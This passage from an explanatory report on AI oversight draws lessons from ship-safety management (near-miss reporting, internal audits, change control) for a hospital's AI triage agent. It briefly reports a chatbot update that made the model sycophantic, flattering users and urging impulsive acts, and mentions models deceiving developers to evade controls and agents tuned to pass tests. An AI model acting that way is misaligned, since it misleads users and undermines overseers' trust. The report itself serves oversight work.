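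The hospital also needs a rule for removing checks. The hospital could require anyone proposing a new check to state how long it takes, how often staff must do it and which existing check it might replace. After six months, the oversight lead could ask whether the check has found anything. Some checks should stay even if they have found nothing, because they guard against rare disasters, but someone should have to argue for keeping them.

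### Whether a reviewer has time to review

If a hospital tells patients that a person checks every AI decision, it is describing its procedure, not whether the checks catch mistakes. Gaube and colleagues cite studies from 2019 to 2025 in which human overseers missed inaccurate outputs, failed to intervene effectively or introduced errors and biases of their own. They also write that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood. A hospital therefore has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch rather than assume they catch most of them.

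According to Gaube and colleagues, catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work. Their framework also includes the time and resources an organisation provides, which are easy to calculate in advance.

Suppose the hospital has a second agent that sorts letters from family doctors by urgency. It makes 400 decisions a day. The procedure requires a nurse to compare each one with the letter and the patient's records before anyone books an appointment, which takes three minutes if done properly. The work requires

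400 decisions × 3 minutes = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours a day.

The hospital has assigned one nurse, who works 7.5 hours. That leaves

7.5 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 400 decisions ≈ 67 seconds for each decision,

without a break or a single phone call. The nurse can't follow the procedure, however conscientious they are. If the software won't release a letter until someone clicks "reviewed", the nurse will click it 400 times a day, and the hospital's records will show perfect compliance. The hospital has three honest options.

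| Option | Reviewers needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 400 decisions for three minutes each | Three, since 20 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 2.7 | Higher staff costs |
| Review 150 decisions for three minutes each | One | No human check on the other 250 |
| Shorten the check to about a minute and review all 400 | One | The shorter check may miss more errors |

Reviewing 150 decisions properly may well be safer than glancing at all 400. The nurse could review the 120 letters where a mistake would do the most harm, plus 30 chosen at random from the rest, because the agent may make serious mistakes in cases that look routine. The hospital should state openly that no person checks the other 250.

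Procedures that fit the available time can outgrow it. If the hospital adds a 20-second check after each of six incidents, the three-minute review becomes a five-minute one, and 400 decisions take more than 33 hours. Each addition looks trivial to the manager who approves it. Ships' manuals grew this way, and the hospital can avoid the problem by recalculating the total time whenever it changes the procedure.

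### Finding the gap

A deployer can check whether practice matches procedure by timing reviews, planting known errors and watching people work. Each method has weaknesses that the others partly make up for.

The software's logs usually record when a nurse opened a letter and when they approved the ranking. The oversight lead should look at the whole range of times and not only the average, because a nurse who spends three minutes on each of 150 letters and no time on the other 250 also averages 67 seconds. They should also look at how the times change towards the end of a shift. Some quick approvals are reasonable, since some letters are obviously urgent. But if half of all approvals take under five seconds, either the check is unnecessary or nurses aren't doing it.

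Managers should not turn these times into a target. If nurses get into trouble for approvals under a minute, some will leave the letter open on the screen while doing something else, and the log will become as unreliable as a ship's record of rest hours. When reviews are very short, managers should first compare the workload with the staff available.

Planted errors measure how often reviewers notice mistakes. Suppose the hospital adds 40 letters about invented patients, each with a wrong ranking, to a month's work, and the nurses correct 28 of them, or 70%. With only 40 letters, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%, but that is precise enough to distinguish real review from approval without checking.

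The result also gives an estimate of how many mistakes remain after review. If the agent misranks 2% of real letters, it makes eight mistakes a day, and reviewers who catch 70% of them leave two or three uncorrected. A reviewer who approved everything would leave all eight but still be correct on 98% of the letters, so a high rate of agreement between reviewer and agent is not evidence of a good review.

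The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because absurd ones are too easy to spot. The hospital should also include correctly ranked test letters, since a nurse could otherwise catch every error by overruling every ranking. Staff should know that the tests exist, but not which letters are tests. Someone must remove each test letter before it takes an appointment from a real patient.

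Logs and test letters don't show why people work as they do. To find out, someone has to sit with the reviewers, preferably a person who has no say in their appraisals, on both a busy Monday and a quiet day. The observer should ask about private notes, shortcuts and homemade lists. For instance, a nurse may have learned that the agent underrates letters that arrive as scanned images, and may check only those with care. This could work better than the official method, or it could miss a different fault. The observer should write down what each shortcut is for and what would happen if it failed. Synergy's inspector photographed the flushing pump but did not record either of these things.

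## Getting incidents and near misses reported

An observer who spends a Monday with nurses sees only what happens that day. The rest of the time, a hospital learns what goes wrong with its AI mainly when someone reports it. Shipping companies depend even more on reports because their ships are out of sight for weeks.

### From a broken rope to a safer fleet

Section 9 of the ISM Code covers the reporting of accidents, hazardous situations and non-conformities. In October 2008, IMO added guidance on near misses. The guidance defines a near miss as a sequence of events or conditions that could have caused a loss and was interrupted only by chance.

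Suppose a mooring rope snaps on the Singapore firm's bulk carrier and whips across an empty deck. The process should then run as follows.

1. **Notice.** A sailor recognises that the rope could have killed someone.
2. **Report.** The sailor tells an officer, and the captain sends the office an account.
3. **Analyse.** The office finds out why the rope broke. It may have been too old, or the winch may have pulled too hard.
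4. **Correct.** The company replaces every rope of the same age and type.
5. **Share.** The office tells its other ships what happened, without naming the crew.

The last step can work well. *The Impact of the ISM Code on the Management of Occupational Health* (Bhattacharya, 2009), a thesis on the same two tanker companies as the 2012 study of paperwork, found that nearly every seafarer valued the circulars describing accidents on other ships. But the same seafarers withheld many of the reports that such circulars depend on.

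Sometimes a near miss goes unreported because the crew don't think it needs reporting. The senior deckhand on one tanker told Bhattacharya that he often smelled gas in a cargo tank after an officer had tested the air with a meter, and that he and the others then ran up to the deck. He saw "no need to report because there is no accident". Under IMO's definition this was a near miss, and a report might have led the company to check how its officers tested tanks.

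Even when someone notices an accident, the report must pass through several people before it reaches a government's statistics. *Mapping accident reporting procedures in the maritime transportation sector* describes a chain from the crew and captain to the shipowner and then to the flag State. If, for example, crews, captains and owners each pass on 80% of the accidents they know about, the flag State hears of only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

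### How many accidents go missing

Researchers can estimate how many accidents go unreported by comparing two incomplete lists of the same set of accidents. *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases* (Hassel, 2010) compared the records of eight countries' maritime authorities for 2005–2009 with a commercial database, IHS Fairplay. If many accidents on one list were missing from the other, many more were probably missing from both.

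On average, about half of all accidents seem to have gone unrecorded. Canada's authority had the most complete records, covering at most 74% of the accidents to Canadian ships. The British and Norwegian authorities, which have a good reputation, recorded just over a third of the accidents to their ships. Greece had the lowest figure, 7%, but this is weaker evidence that crews failed to report accidents, because Greece used a narrower definition of an accident and had lost some of its data.

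Hassel counted accidents such as fires, collisions and groundings, but not work injuries or near misses, which are easier to hide because they usually don't damage the ship. In a 2004 study cited by Bhattacharya, Jensen and colleagues asked seafarers about their own injuries and found a rate nearly three times the official one.

Hospital staff also underreport incidents. In another study that Bhattacharya cites, Stanhope and colleagues (1999) reviewed the notes of 500 births in two London maternity units and found 196 incidents that staff should have reported under the hospitals' rules. Staff had reported fewer than a quarter of them, with nearly half of the serious incidents reported but only about 15% of the minor ones. A hospital that relies on its nurses to report a triage agent's mistakes should expect to miss most of the small ones, which are often the first sign of a fault.

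### Why crews keep quiet

One night, the researcher Bhattacharya watched about 200 litres of oil spray from a tank during loading. Around 20 litres went into the sea. Only the duty officer and one sailor also saw it. The officer had the oil cleaned up and told neither the captain nor the company, because a report "could ruin my career". A captain said he hadn't reported an engineer's mistake that cut the ship's power and nearly caused a collision, because the managers would have found out who the engineer was.

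Both companies said they had a "no-blame" culture, but some of their managers admitted they could not ignore a bad report when deciding on a promotion. One company's form had more than 60 questions, including whether the person had taken short cuts or been "pre-occupied with other thoughts". Bhattacharya read 50 completed reports chosen at random from the two companies, and in 42 of them managers had found some error by a seafarer. Many of those findings may have been correct. But the manuals' examples of root causes were a lack of knowledge, skill, motivation or physical or mental capability, so an investigator who followed them would have been unlikely to look for a fault in the office.

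Captains also feared prosecution, because port officials might read their reports. Ordinary sailors feared for their next contract and worried that colleagues would resent any extra checks that followed a report. They also regarded small injuries as part of the job.

Seafarers at other companies also fear the shore office. Xue, Tang and Walters, in *Decoupled implementation?*, studied two Chinese chemical-tanker companies through four voyages and interviews with 14 managers and 55 seafarers. Managers officially wanted reports, and one company paid 200 yuan for each near miss reported. But a manager at the other company told the researchers, "Generally if they do not report any problem, it is good news."

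Before sending a written report, senior officers phoned the superintendent, the manager in charge of their ship, to agree on what it should say. When one crew reported that a lifeboat engine would not start by hand, a superintendent asked the captain to check more thoroughly before reporting. The crew took this as a hint that they should not have reported the fault. Reports of faults that were expensive to repair were especially unwelcome. One engineer said the office would ask, "Should the ship be scrapped to eliminate the problem?"

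Safety bonuses made crews even less willing to report accidents. Both companies paid one, worth a tenth of a seafarer's salary at one of them, and an accident could cost the whole crew part of it. On one voyage a roller tore off a crew member's thumbnail. Nobody reported it, because the officers expected the office to blame a breach of procedure and cut everyone's bonus. The second engineer said the real cause was fatigue. The company therefore missed a warning that its crew was overtired, and its injury record looked better than it should have.

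Some seafarers and auditors gave similar accounts to IMO's panel for the 2024 study. A recognized organization said that some companies set a target of zero non-conformities (NCs), so the master "will fight against any NC". One seafarer wrote that when a report traced an incident to poor support from the office, the office told the crew to change the report, and that anyone who refused had no future in the company.

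Companies have their own reasons not to report accidents to the authorities. Lloyd's List's *Increase in incidents of deaths at sea* mentions costly delays, higher insurance premiums and a damaged reputation that may put off the next customer. A superintendent who softens a report may be under the same kind of pressure as the crew.

Not every crew is afraid to report. Mbong and Bygvraa's *Analysis of the implementation of the International Safety Management Code* describes interviews with four seafarers and two industry representatives in Denmark, who said that people on their ships were free to report any accident or near miss. Six short interviews are a small sample, and the seafarers had not experienced an accident at their companies. But the tanker studies cover only four companies, so their findings may not apply to the whole industry.

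### Why quotas don't help

A company might respond to underreporting by setting a quota. One of the Chinese companies required every ship to report two near misses a month. It also forbade crews to repeat any case already reported by a ship in the fleet, reasoning that everyone should have learned from it. Crews ran out of new cases. "The only way is to fabricate something," one officer said. Others looked for something harmless to report, such as flour left on a fire-fighting station.

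The ban on repeat reports probably did more damage than the quota. If ropes of one type snap on three ships, the office needs the second and third reports to see the pattern, and the ban would have kept it from getting them.

Inspectors from the oil and chemical industries unintentionally encouraged crews to report for show. According to Xue and colleagues, an inspector who found no reports on a ship treated that as a deficiency, while an officer said that a large number would make inspectors suspicious. Crews therefore aimed for a few minor reports with easy solutions. In Bhattacharya's study, a captain filled in about two near-miss forms a month, choosing cases that could not hurt anyone on board.

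The number of reports is a poor target, whether the aim is to lower it or raise it. A hospital that rewards departments for having few AI incidents will hear of few, because staff will leave some unreported. If it instead requires five reports a month from each department, staff will file some only to meet the quota, and reviewing those will take time.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The IMO's panel wanted the Code to include safety culture as an objective and to explain how it relates to a "just culture". In a just culture, an organization does not punish people for honest mistakes they report, but still holds them accountable for recklessness and deliberate harm. This is more credible than a promise never to blame anyone, because no employer could keep that promise if a captain sailed drunk.

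All four companies in the tanker studies had some form of no-blame policy, but their crews did not believe it. The companies still used reports to judge people, so the studies are not evidence that a just culture fails. They suggest that declaring a policy achieves little unless the company also changes what happens after a report, for example by keeping reports away from those who decide on bonuses and contracts.

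According to Xue and colleagues, surveys and interviews in Norway and Finland (Oltedal and McArthur, 2011; Kongsvik and colleagues, 2012; Lappalainen and colleagues, 2011) also linked reporting to safety training, feedback on earlier reports and pressure for efficiency. Feedback is the easiest of these to provide, and someone who hears within a week what the office did about a report has a reason to write another.

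Anonymity can greatly increase reporting. Bhattacharya cites a study by Stump (2000) of an American hospital where reports rose more than fivefold within six months after it introduced an anonymous paper form. That is a large effect for an inexpensive measure, although a single hospital may not be typical and more reports do not prove that patients were safer.

One of the tanker companies Bhattacharya studied had a one-page anonymous form that only the captains and safety officers used. The forms went to the office with the ship's other papers, so the office knew which ship they came from. The ship also kept numbered copies, and a sailor with 25 years' experience feared that someone would recognise his handwriting. It is hard to stay anonymous in a crew of 20, or among three nurses on a night shift. The recipient of an anonymous report also can't ask the reporter for details, such as what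 the screen showed.

Confidential schemes outside the company avoid some of these difficulties. The recipient knows who is reporting, can ask questions, and removes the names before passing anything on. NASA, the American space agency, has run such a scheme for US aviation since 1976. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional rule breaches if the person reports them to NASA within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Merchant seafarers can use the maritime programme of CHIRP, a British charity. Such schemes are good at spreading warnings, but they cannot repair faulty equipment. They also can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

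A crew needs someone who can compel the company to act on a problem like the lifeboat engine. For this purpose, IMO's panel wanted to copy the complaint procedure in the Maritime Labour Convention. The Convention lets seafarers complain to officials in port, who must protect their confidentiality, and the panel suggested allowing anonymous reports as well. Nobody has tested such a procedure for breaches of the ISM Code. If an official boards a ship and goes straight to the lifeboat, the company will know that somebody complained, so the procedure would also need a real penalty for retaliation.

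An organisation probably needs more than one of these remedies, because they address different problems. A just culture and quick feedback encourage everyday reports, a confidential scheme collects what people won't tell their employer, and a complaint to an authority is for dangers that the employer knows about but does not fix.

### What the hospital should record

The following scheme for the triage agent is an inference from this evidence. An AI incident is an event in which the agent's output, action or failure contributed to harm. A near miss could have led to harm but did not, either because somebody stepped in or by luck. The hospital also needs reports of dangerous conditions that have not yet affected a patient.

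| Event | Example | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | A patient with a heart attack waits two hours because the agent ranked the case as minor | Oversight lead, chief executive and provider at once; the authorities as the law requires |
| Near miss | A nurse notices the same mistake and calls a doctor in time | Oversight lead the same day; provider if the agent may be at fault |
| Dangerous condition | Oxygen readings stop reaching the agent | Oversight lead, integrator and provider at once |
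| Stop | The nurse in charge switches the agent off | Oversight lead at once, or the deputy at night |

Nurses may overrule the agent 30 times a day, mostly on matters of judgement, which is too many cases to investigate. The hospital could count a case as a near miss only if a nurse raises a patient's urgency by two levels or more, or moves anyone into the most urgent group. The software can detect these cases without anyone filling in a form.

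For everything else, the form must be short. A senior officer on one of the tankers Bhattacharya studied said his company's long form took four hours. A nurse should need to answer only three questions: what the agent did, what the nurse did about it, and whether a patient could have been hurt. The software can add the time, the data the agent received, its ranking and its version number. The version number matters because a recent update may have introduced the fault.

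Reports should go straight to the AI oversight lead, who should keep repeated reports of the same fault and count them.

### What automatic logs change

The officer who cleaned up the oil spill could be fairly sure that no record of it existed. A nurse or manager has less control over what the hospital knows, because the agent can record every ranking whether or not anyone complains. The log can include cases that people don't report because they fear losing their contracts, as well as minor ones they are too busy to report.

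A log of an agent's actions doesn't show whether they were right. If a triage agent ranks a heart attack as indigestion, the log entry looks like any other until somebody compares it with the diagnosis. The log also leaves out what happens away from the computer. For example, a nurse who has stopped trusting the rankings for elderly patients might walk round the waiting room to check on them. That nurse may be preventing several incidents a week, but nobody would find out without talking to them.

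Logs also depend on the honesty of whoever keeps them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial production, but they are ready to use only if the deployer cooperates. A hospital that wanted to hide incidents could delete the log entries or never review them.

Logs are most useful when combined with staff reports, because comparing the two helps estimate how many events both missed. Suppose that over three months staff report 40 events in which the agent endangered a patient. A doctor who has not seen these reports searches the logs for the same period and finds 50 such events, 10 of which staff had also reported.

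The log review found 10 of the 40 events that staff reported, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the other events, its 50 finds are a quarter of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200 events.

Staff reported 40 of the 200 events, or a fifth. The two lists together contain 80 different events (40 + 50 − 10), so about 120 are on neither list.

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an event reported by staff is as likely as any other to turn up in the log review. This is rarely quite true. Both the nurses and the doctor tend to notice a dramatic mistake, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Hassel expected the same of shipping databases, since a well-publicised accident tends to reach both, and therefore treated the formula's result as a lower limit. The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap shrinks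 if nurses don't bother to report mistakes they know the log will show.

Matching the lists also requires care. If the hospital failed to recognise five of the ten shared events because the times differed, the overlap would be 5 and the estimate would rise to 400. Even with perfect matching, ten shared events are so few that the 95% range is wide, roughly 110 to 270 by a standard formula that Hassel also uses. Some events may also be missing from both lists. If the agent's mistake sends home a patient who then falls ill in another city, the event may never appear in the nurses' reports or the log.

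The estimate is rough, but it can show whether reports rose because there was more harm or only because staff reported more of it. Suppose that in the next three months staff report 80 events, the log review again finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is still 200 (80 × 50 ÷ 20), so the agent is probably no more dangerous than before. Staff now report two-fifths of the events instead of a fifth.

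### Reporting laws and whom they bind

Most of the new laws on AI incidents do not apply to a hospital. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What and how fast | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
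| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents within 15 days, 10 if someone has died, or 2 if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure | With the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

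The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Ansari points out that the main legal thresholds for advanced AI are based on the computing power a developer used to train a model, not the computing power used afterwards. A hospital that trains no models is therefore outside the American laws in the table, however many patients its agent ranks. Article 73 is instead based on what a system is for. It will bind the agent's provider, which will rely on the hospital's reports under Article 26.

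If an AI agent counts as a medical device, European device law already requires its manufacturer to report serious incidents, with deadlines similar to those in Article 73 of the EU AI Act. For such agents, Article 73 will cover only breaches of fundamental rights and leave injuries to patients to the device rules.

These laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. SB 53 also covers cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. No law in the table would require a hospital to report the heart attack that a nurse caught in time, so the hospital has to collect such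 cases for its own benefit.

### Protecting people who report

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees, mainly those who assess and manage critical safety risks, for reporting serious dangers to the authorities or within the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union's general whistleblower law covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

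A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether an employer has punished someone for raising a concern. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI spoke of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

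The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

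The public accounts do not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect sensitive information, even from an evaluator it works with, and a researcher can sincerely believe that a disclosure was part of the job. Either way, colleagues who see someone lose a job after contact with an outside body, and who cannot tell which rule that person broke, may decide to say less. The seafarers in the tanker studies also judged the risk of reporting by what they thought had happened to others, regardless of the written policy.

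A hospital can reduce uncertainty about reporting by writing the rules in advance. It could list the outside bodies that staff may contact about its AI triage agent without asking permission, such as the provider's safety team and the medical-device authority. It could also state what staff may send, for instance a description of the fault and the agent's version number but no patient names. If a manager wants to discipline someone who has reported a problem in the past year, a person outside that department should first review whether the hospital would have taken the same step without the report.

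## Auditing from inside and controlling changes

A hospital learns from staff reports only what somebody noticed and decided to mention, so it has to look for the rest itself. Shipping companies are expected to do the same under sections 9 (reports and corrective action) and 12 (audits and reviews) of the ISM Code.

### The company's own checks

Suppose an internal auditor from the Singapore firm boards its bulk carrier and asks the crew to start the emergency fire pump. The pump doesn't start, although the log has an entry for a test last month. The auditor records a non-conformity, an engineer replaces a dead battery, and the pump runs.

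That repair fixes one pump, but the company still has to do a root-cause analysis to find out why the battery was dead and why the log was wrong. Perhaps the test sheet includes inspecting the pump but not starting it. The corrective action would then be to rewrite the sheet and check the pumps on the other ships. A few months later, somebody should ask another crew to start their pump, to see whether the new sheet has helped. Senior managers also discuss such findings from the whole fleet in a management review, and might conclude that the firm spends too little on maintenance.

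IMO's *Revised Guidelines for the Operational Implementation of the International Safety Management* (2013) state that internal auditors need a training course and that the designated person should verify their independence. They also state that anyone who reports a fault should get an acknowledgement that includes any decision on it. The management review should consider audit results, accidents, the masters' own reviews of the system and the findings of port inspectors. The company should tell all the personnel involved the review's conclusions.

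The guidelines call the Code's principles "self-regulatory", so much depends on the company's own checks. External auditors normally verify a ship's system only about every two and a half years.

### Clean reports and quick fixes

Most of the groups interviewed for IMO's 2024 study said that internal audits were of low quality and that some auditors did not go on board. One participant called remote internal auditing "complete garbage". A port State control official said that some ships had no internal audit report on board when asked for one, and that others had a perfect report while inspectors were walking around the ship and preparing to detain it.

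Some companies also leave faults out of their internal audits on purpose. A recognized organization told the panel that some company representatives expect the external auditor to raise problems the company already knows about. Perhaps a safety manager who cannot get money for a repair hopes that an outsider's finding will help secure it. If so, the internal audit has failed because the people who control the budget ignore its findings.

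Sections 9 and 12 together accounted for 26.4% of the non-conformities that recognized organizations found in company audits, and for 22.5% in one flag State's data. These are shares of findings, so they don't show how many companies fail at checking themselves. The share may also be higher because outsiders can easily spot an overdue internal audit. But among major non-conformities, it was almost as high, at 24.0%.

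The panel also cites studies in which companies used "quick fixes" to close non-conformities. Something similar happened on the *Dali*. According to the NTSB, the ship lost power twice in port on 25 March 2024, the day before it hit the Baltimore bridge. The second blackout happened because the flushing pump did not restart after a loss of power. The crew restored power but sailed the next day with the same pump still feeding the generators.

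Companies normally have three months to complete corrective action after an external audit. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS) wants governments to be able to extend this deadline when, for example, a spare part is unavailable. It also proposes a one-month extension for internal audits, although the ISM Code already allows three months in exceptional circumstances. A missing part is a fair reason for a late repair, but the ship still needs protection in the meantime. An extension for repairing a fire pump should depend on the company putting a portable pump on board.

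### Preparing ships for the auditor

In April 2017 an American court fined Princess Cruise Lines $40 million for deliberately dumping oily waste from a ship and covering it up, and put the company on probation for five years. During that time, its parent group, Carnival, had to follow an environmental compliance plan on all its ships that could trade in US ports. An outside auditor inspected the ships, and a monitor reported to the judge. The plan was separate from the ISM Code but used similar tools.

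In 2019 Carnival admitted six violations of probation and had to pay another $20 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*. Two of the violations were for sending teams to ships, without telling the court, to find and fix problems before the outside auditor arrived. The first of these programmes ran from June to early December 2017, according to *Government's Final Status Report* (2022), the U.S. prosecutors' account of the probation. The judge told Carnival to stop. A second programme began about five days after the first ended and ran until March 2018, without the knowledge of the manager responsible for compliance across the company.

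Internal audits are meant to find and fix faults, and the teams Carnival sent ahead of the outside auditor may well have improved the ships they visited. But Carnival did not share what the teams found, and court documents showed that one purpose of the visits was to avoid adverse findings. The outside auditor therefore saw ships that a team had just prepared, which were poor evidence about the rest of the fleet. The settlement added 15 audits a year to the roughly 37 already taking place.

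Carnival also tried to narrow the definition of a major non-conformity to exclude problems that the company had found first and fixed. The prosecutors objected that who finds a problem doesn't change how serious it is. Carnival's idea had some logic, since a company that is penalized just as heavily for faults it finds itself has less reason to look for them. A better answer is to record every fault at its true seriousness and reduce the penalty when the company reports its own.

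Princess pleaded guilty to another violation in 2022, over its internal investigations. It admitted that investigators could not set the scope of their own work and that managers had influenced and delayed draft reports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*. In at least one case, an executive who was the subject of allegations could comment on the draft. Carnival had to let its investigators open cases themselves and report to a board committee, and had to accept limits on management's power to remove the head of the investigative team.

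The monitor and the outside auditor blamed a culture that avoided unwelcome information, including at the top. Carnival's chairman and chief executive had signed a statement quoting this finding, but at the hearing they treated it as the monitor's and auditor's opinion. The companies pleaded guilty to the violations, so those are not in dispute.

A hospital department could prepare for an audit of its triage agent too, for instance by putting its most careful nurses on duty that day. To get around this, the auditor can use the agent's logs to pick random cases from the previous month, when nobody knew which ones would be checked. Departments should remain free to check themselves beforehand, provided they record what they find.

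### Changes that nobody assessed

Carnival's probation also led the company to promise to develop a procedure for analysing requested changes to major equipment and systems on new ships before delivery. A design change on its new ship *Mardi Gras* had caused working conditions that prosecutors called intolerable.

Management of change, which IMO's panel wanted to add to the Code, applies the same idea to any change in a company's equipment, procedures, technology or organisation. The crew of the *Dali* switched to the flushing pump without any such check. In a short review, someone might have asked whether the pump would restart by itself after a blackout.

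The panel would model the new rule on ISO 9001. Only a few of the groups it interviewed had raised the subject, so the proposal rests more on practice elsewhere than on the panel's own data. A rule about changes would give people a definite time to look for new risks. The Code's existing requirement that companies assess all identified risks arguably covers changes already, but it doesn't specify when to look for new ones. After the *Dali* accident, the NTSB recommended that the US Coast Guard ask IMO to revise the Code so that it fully includes safety risk management and safety assurance.

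An AI provider can replace the model behind a hospital's triage agent overnight, whereas a shipbuilder cannot replace a pump from its office while the ship is at sea. The hospital's manual, training slides and risk assessment will look the same after the model is replaced, so the hospital needs to watch for several kinds of change.

| What changes | Who can change it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
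| Model | Model developer or agent's provider | The agent ranks stroke symptoms lower than before |
| Instructions to the model | Provider or hospital | A new line about avoiding unnecessary tests leads the agent to order too few |
| Tools and data | Provider, integrator or laboratory | The laboratory renames a test and the agent no longer finds the result |
| Use | Hospital staff | Nurses start using the agent for children, although nobody tested it on them |
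| Staffing | Hospital managers | The department cuts the post of the nurse who caught most of the errors |

### An update that changed a model's behaviour

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in the chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

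OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. But it had told its testers to focus on tone and style and had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". The company released the update anyway because the new version had done well in A/B tests, which give users different versions and compare their reactions.

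Updates like this were routine. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, according to a blog post about the incident (Willison, 2025). The name stayed the same throughout, so an organisation that wrote "GPT-4o" in its risk assessment would not have needed to correct that entry after any of them.

ChatGPT is a consumer product, and a hospital might have a contract that keeps its agent on a fixed version for a time. The incident is still a warning against relying on the provider's tests or on users' approval. The tests may not check for the fault that matters in an emergency department, and nurses might well prefer an agent that agrees with them more often, including when they are wrong.

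### A procedure for updates

The following procedure for the triage agent is inferred from these cases and ordinary software practice. It has four steps: notice, retesting, limited release and rollback.

The contract should require the provider to give advance notice, say 30 days, of any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. The notice should state what will change and why, and the provider must also report changes made by the developer of the underlying model. The hospital's own staff should give the AI oversight lead the same notice before they edit the agent's instructions or use it for something new.

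The hospital then retests the agent on its own cases. Suppose it keeps 400 past cases, with names removed, for which two doctors have agreed on the right urgency. The old and new versions each rank 12 of them too low, an error rate of 3%. A case-by-case comparison shows that the new version has corrected eight of the old mistakes but made eight new ones, five of them in stroke patients. The hospital should refuse this update even though the overall error rate is the same.

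The test cases should include known weak points, such as missing oxygen readings, and the hospital should add new ones after every serious incident. It should also withhold some cases from the provider, which might otherwise adjust the agent to pass them. Testers need a place to write that something seems off, and someone should look into each remark before the release.

If the new version passes, it can first run in the background, where it ranks real patients but nobody acts on its rankings. After that, one part of the department can use it, with a nurse checking every decision. The length of the trial matters. Suppose the trial covers 150 patients a day and the update contains a fault that affects one patient in 500. The chance of meeting at least one affected patient is

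one day: 1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

one week: 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁵⁰ ≈ 88%.

A single quiet day would therefore probably miss the fault. Even a week helps only if the nurse recognises the mistake when it happens.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. The provider has to keep that version available, and the hospital should practise the switch to find out how long it takes, rather than rely on a promise in the contract. The hospital should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as the new version ranking one patient from the most urgent group as minor. If the old version is no longer available or has a dangerous fault, the department goes back to manual triage.

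Testing an update for four weeks can also be dangerous, because the update may repair a security hole or a fault that is already harming patients. The hospital therefore needs a faster process for urgent updates. The oversight lead could approve them after a few hours of tests on the most dangerous conditions, with extra nurses on duty until the full set of tests is complete.

Some changes will arrive without notice. To detect them, the hospital could run the same 60 invented cases through the agent every night. If a hidden change altered the ranking of 5% of such cases, the chance that at least one of the 60 would be ranked differently is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Many AI models give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, so the hospital must first measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

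### Auditing the agent in use

Staff can complete the paperwork for an update without following the procedure, so someone has to check whether they follow it. Davis and colleagues searched for AI audits that cover the system around the model as well as the model itself. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that qualified. Nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one. Health care was the most common field, but a hospital's internal auditor will still find many suggested methods and few with a record of use. Davis and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Rismani and colleagues, in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system.

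Davis and colleagues note that aviation auditors test for a fault at the level where it arises, so finding a system-wide fault requires testing the whole system. For the triage agent, that means following real cases from beginning to end. The auditor takes one patient and finds out which data reached the agent, which version ranked the patient, which tests it ordered, what the nurse did and what the doctor later diagnosed. This reveals missing readings and unrecorded updates, which a review of the manual would miss.

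The auditor should also visit the department, because only reading logs from an office is much like auditing a ship without boarding it. In interviews, the auditor should ask staff to show what they do when a reading is missing, rather than ask whether they follow the procedure, because it's hard to demonstrate a step they have never performed. The auditor should talk to nurses without their managers present and include the night shift. The oversight lead may organise the audit, but somebody else must examine the lead's decisions, such as approvals of updates. Two hospitals could lend each other auditors for this.

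### How many cases to check

Suppose staff breach the procedure in 2% of cases, for instance by not recording why they overruled the agent. If the auditor picks 60 cases at random from a large number, there is about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) that none of them contains a breach and the department gets a clean report despite having a problem.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs a sample of *n* cases such that

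1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

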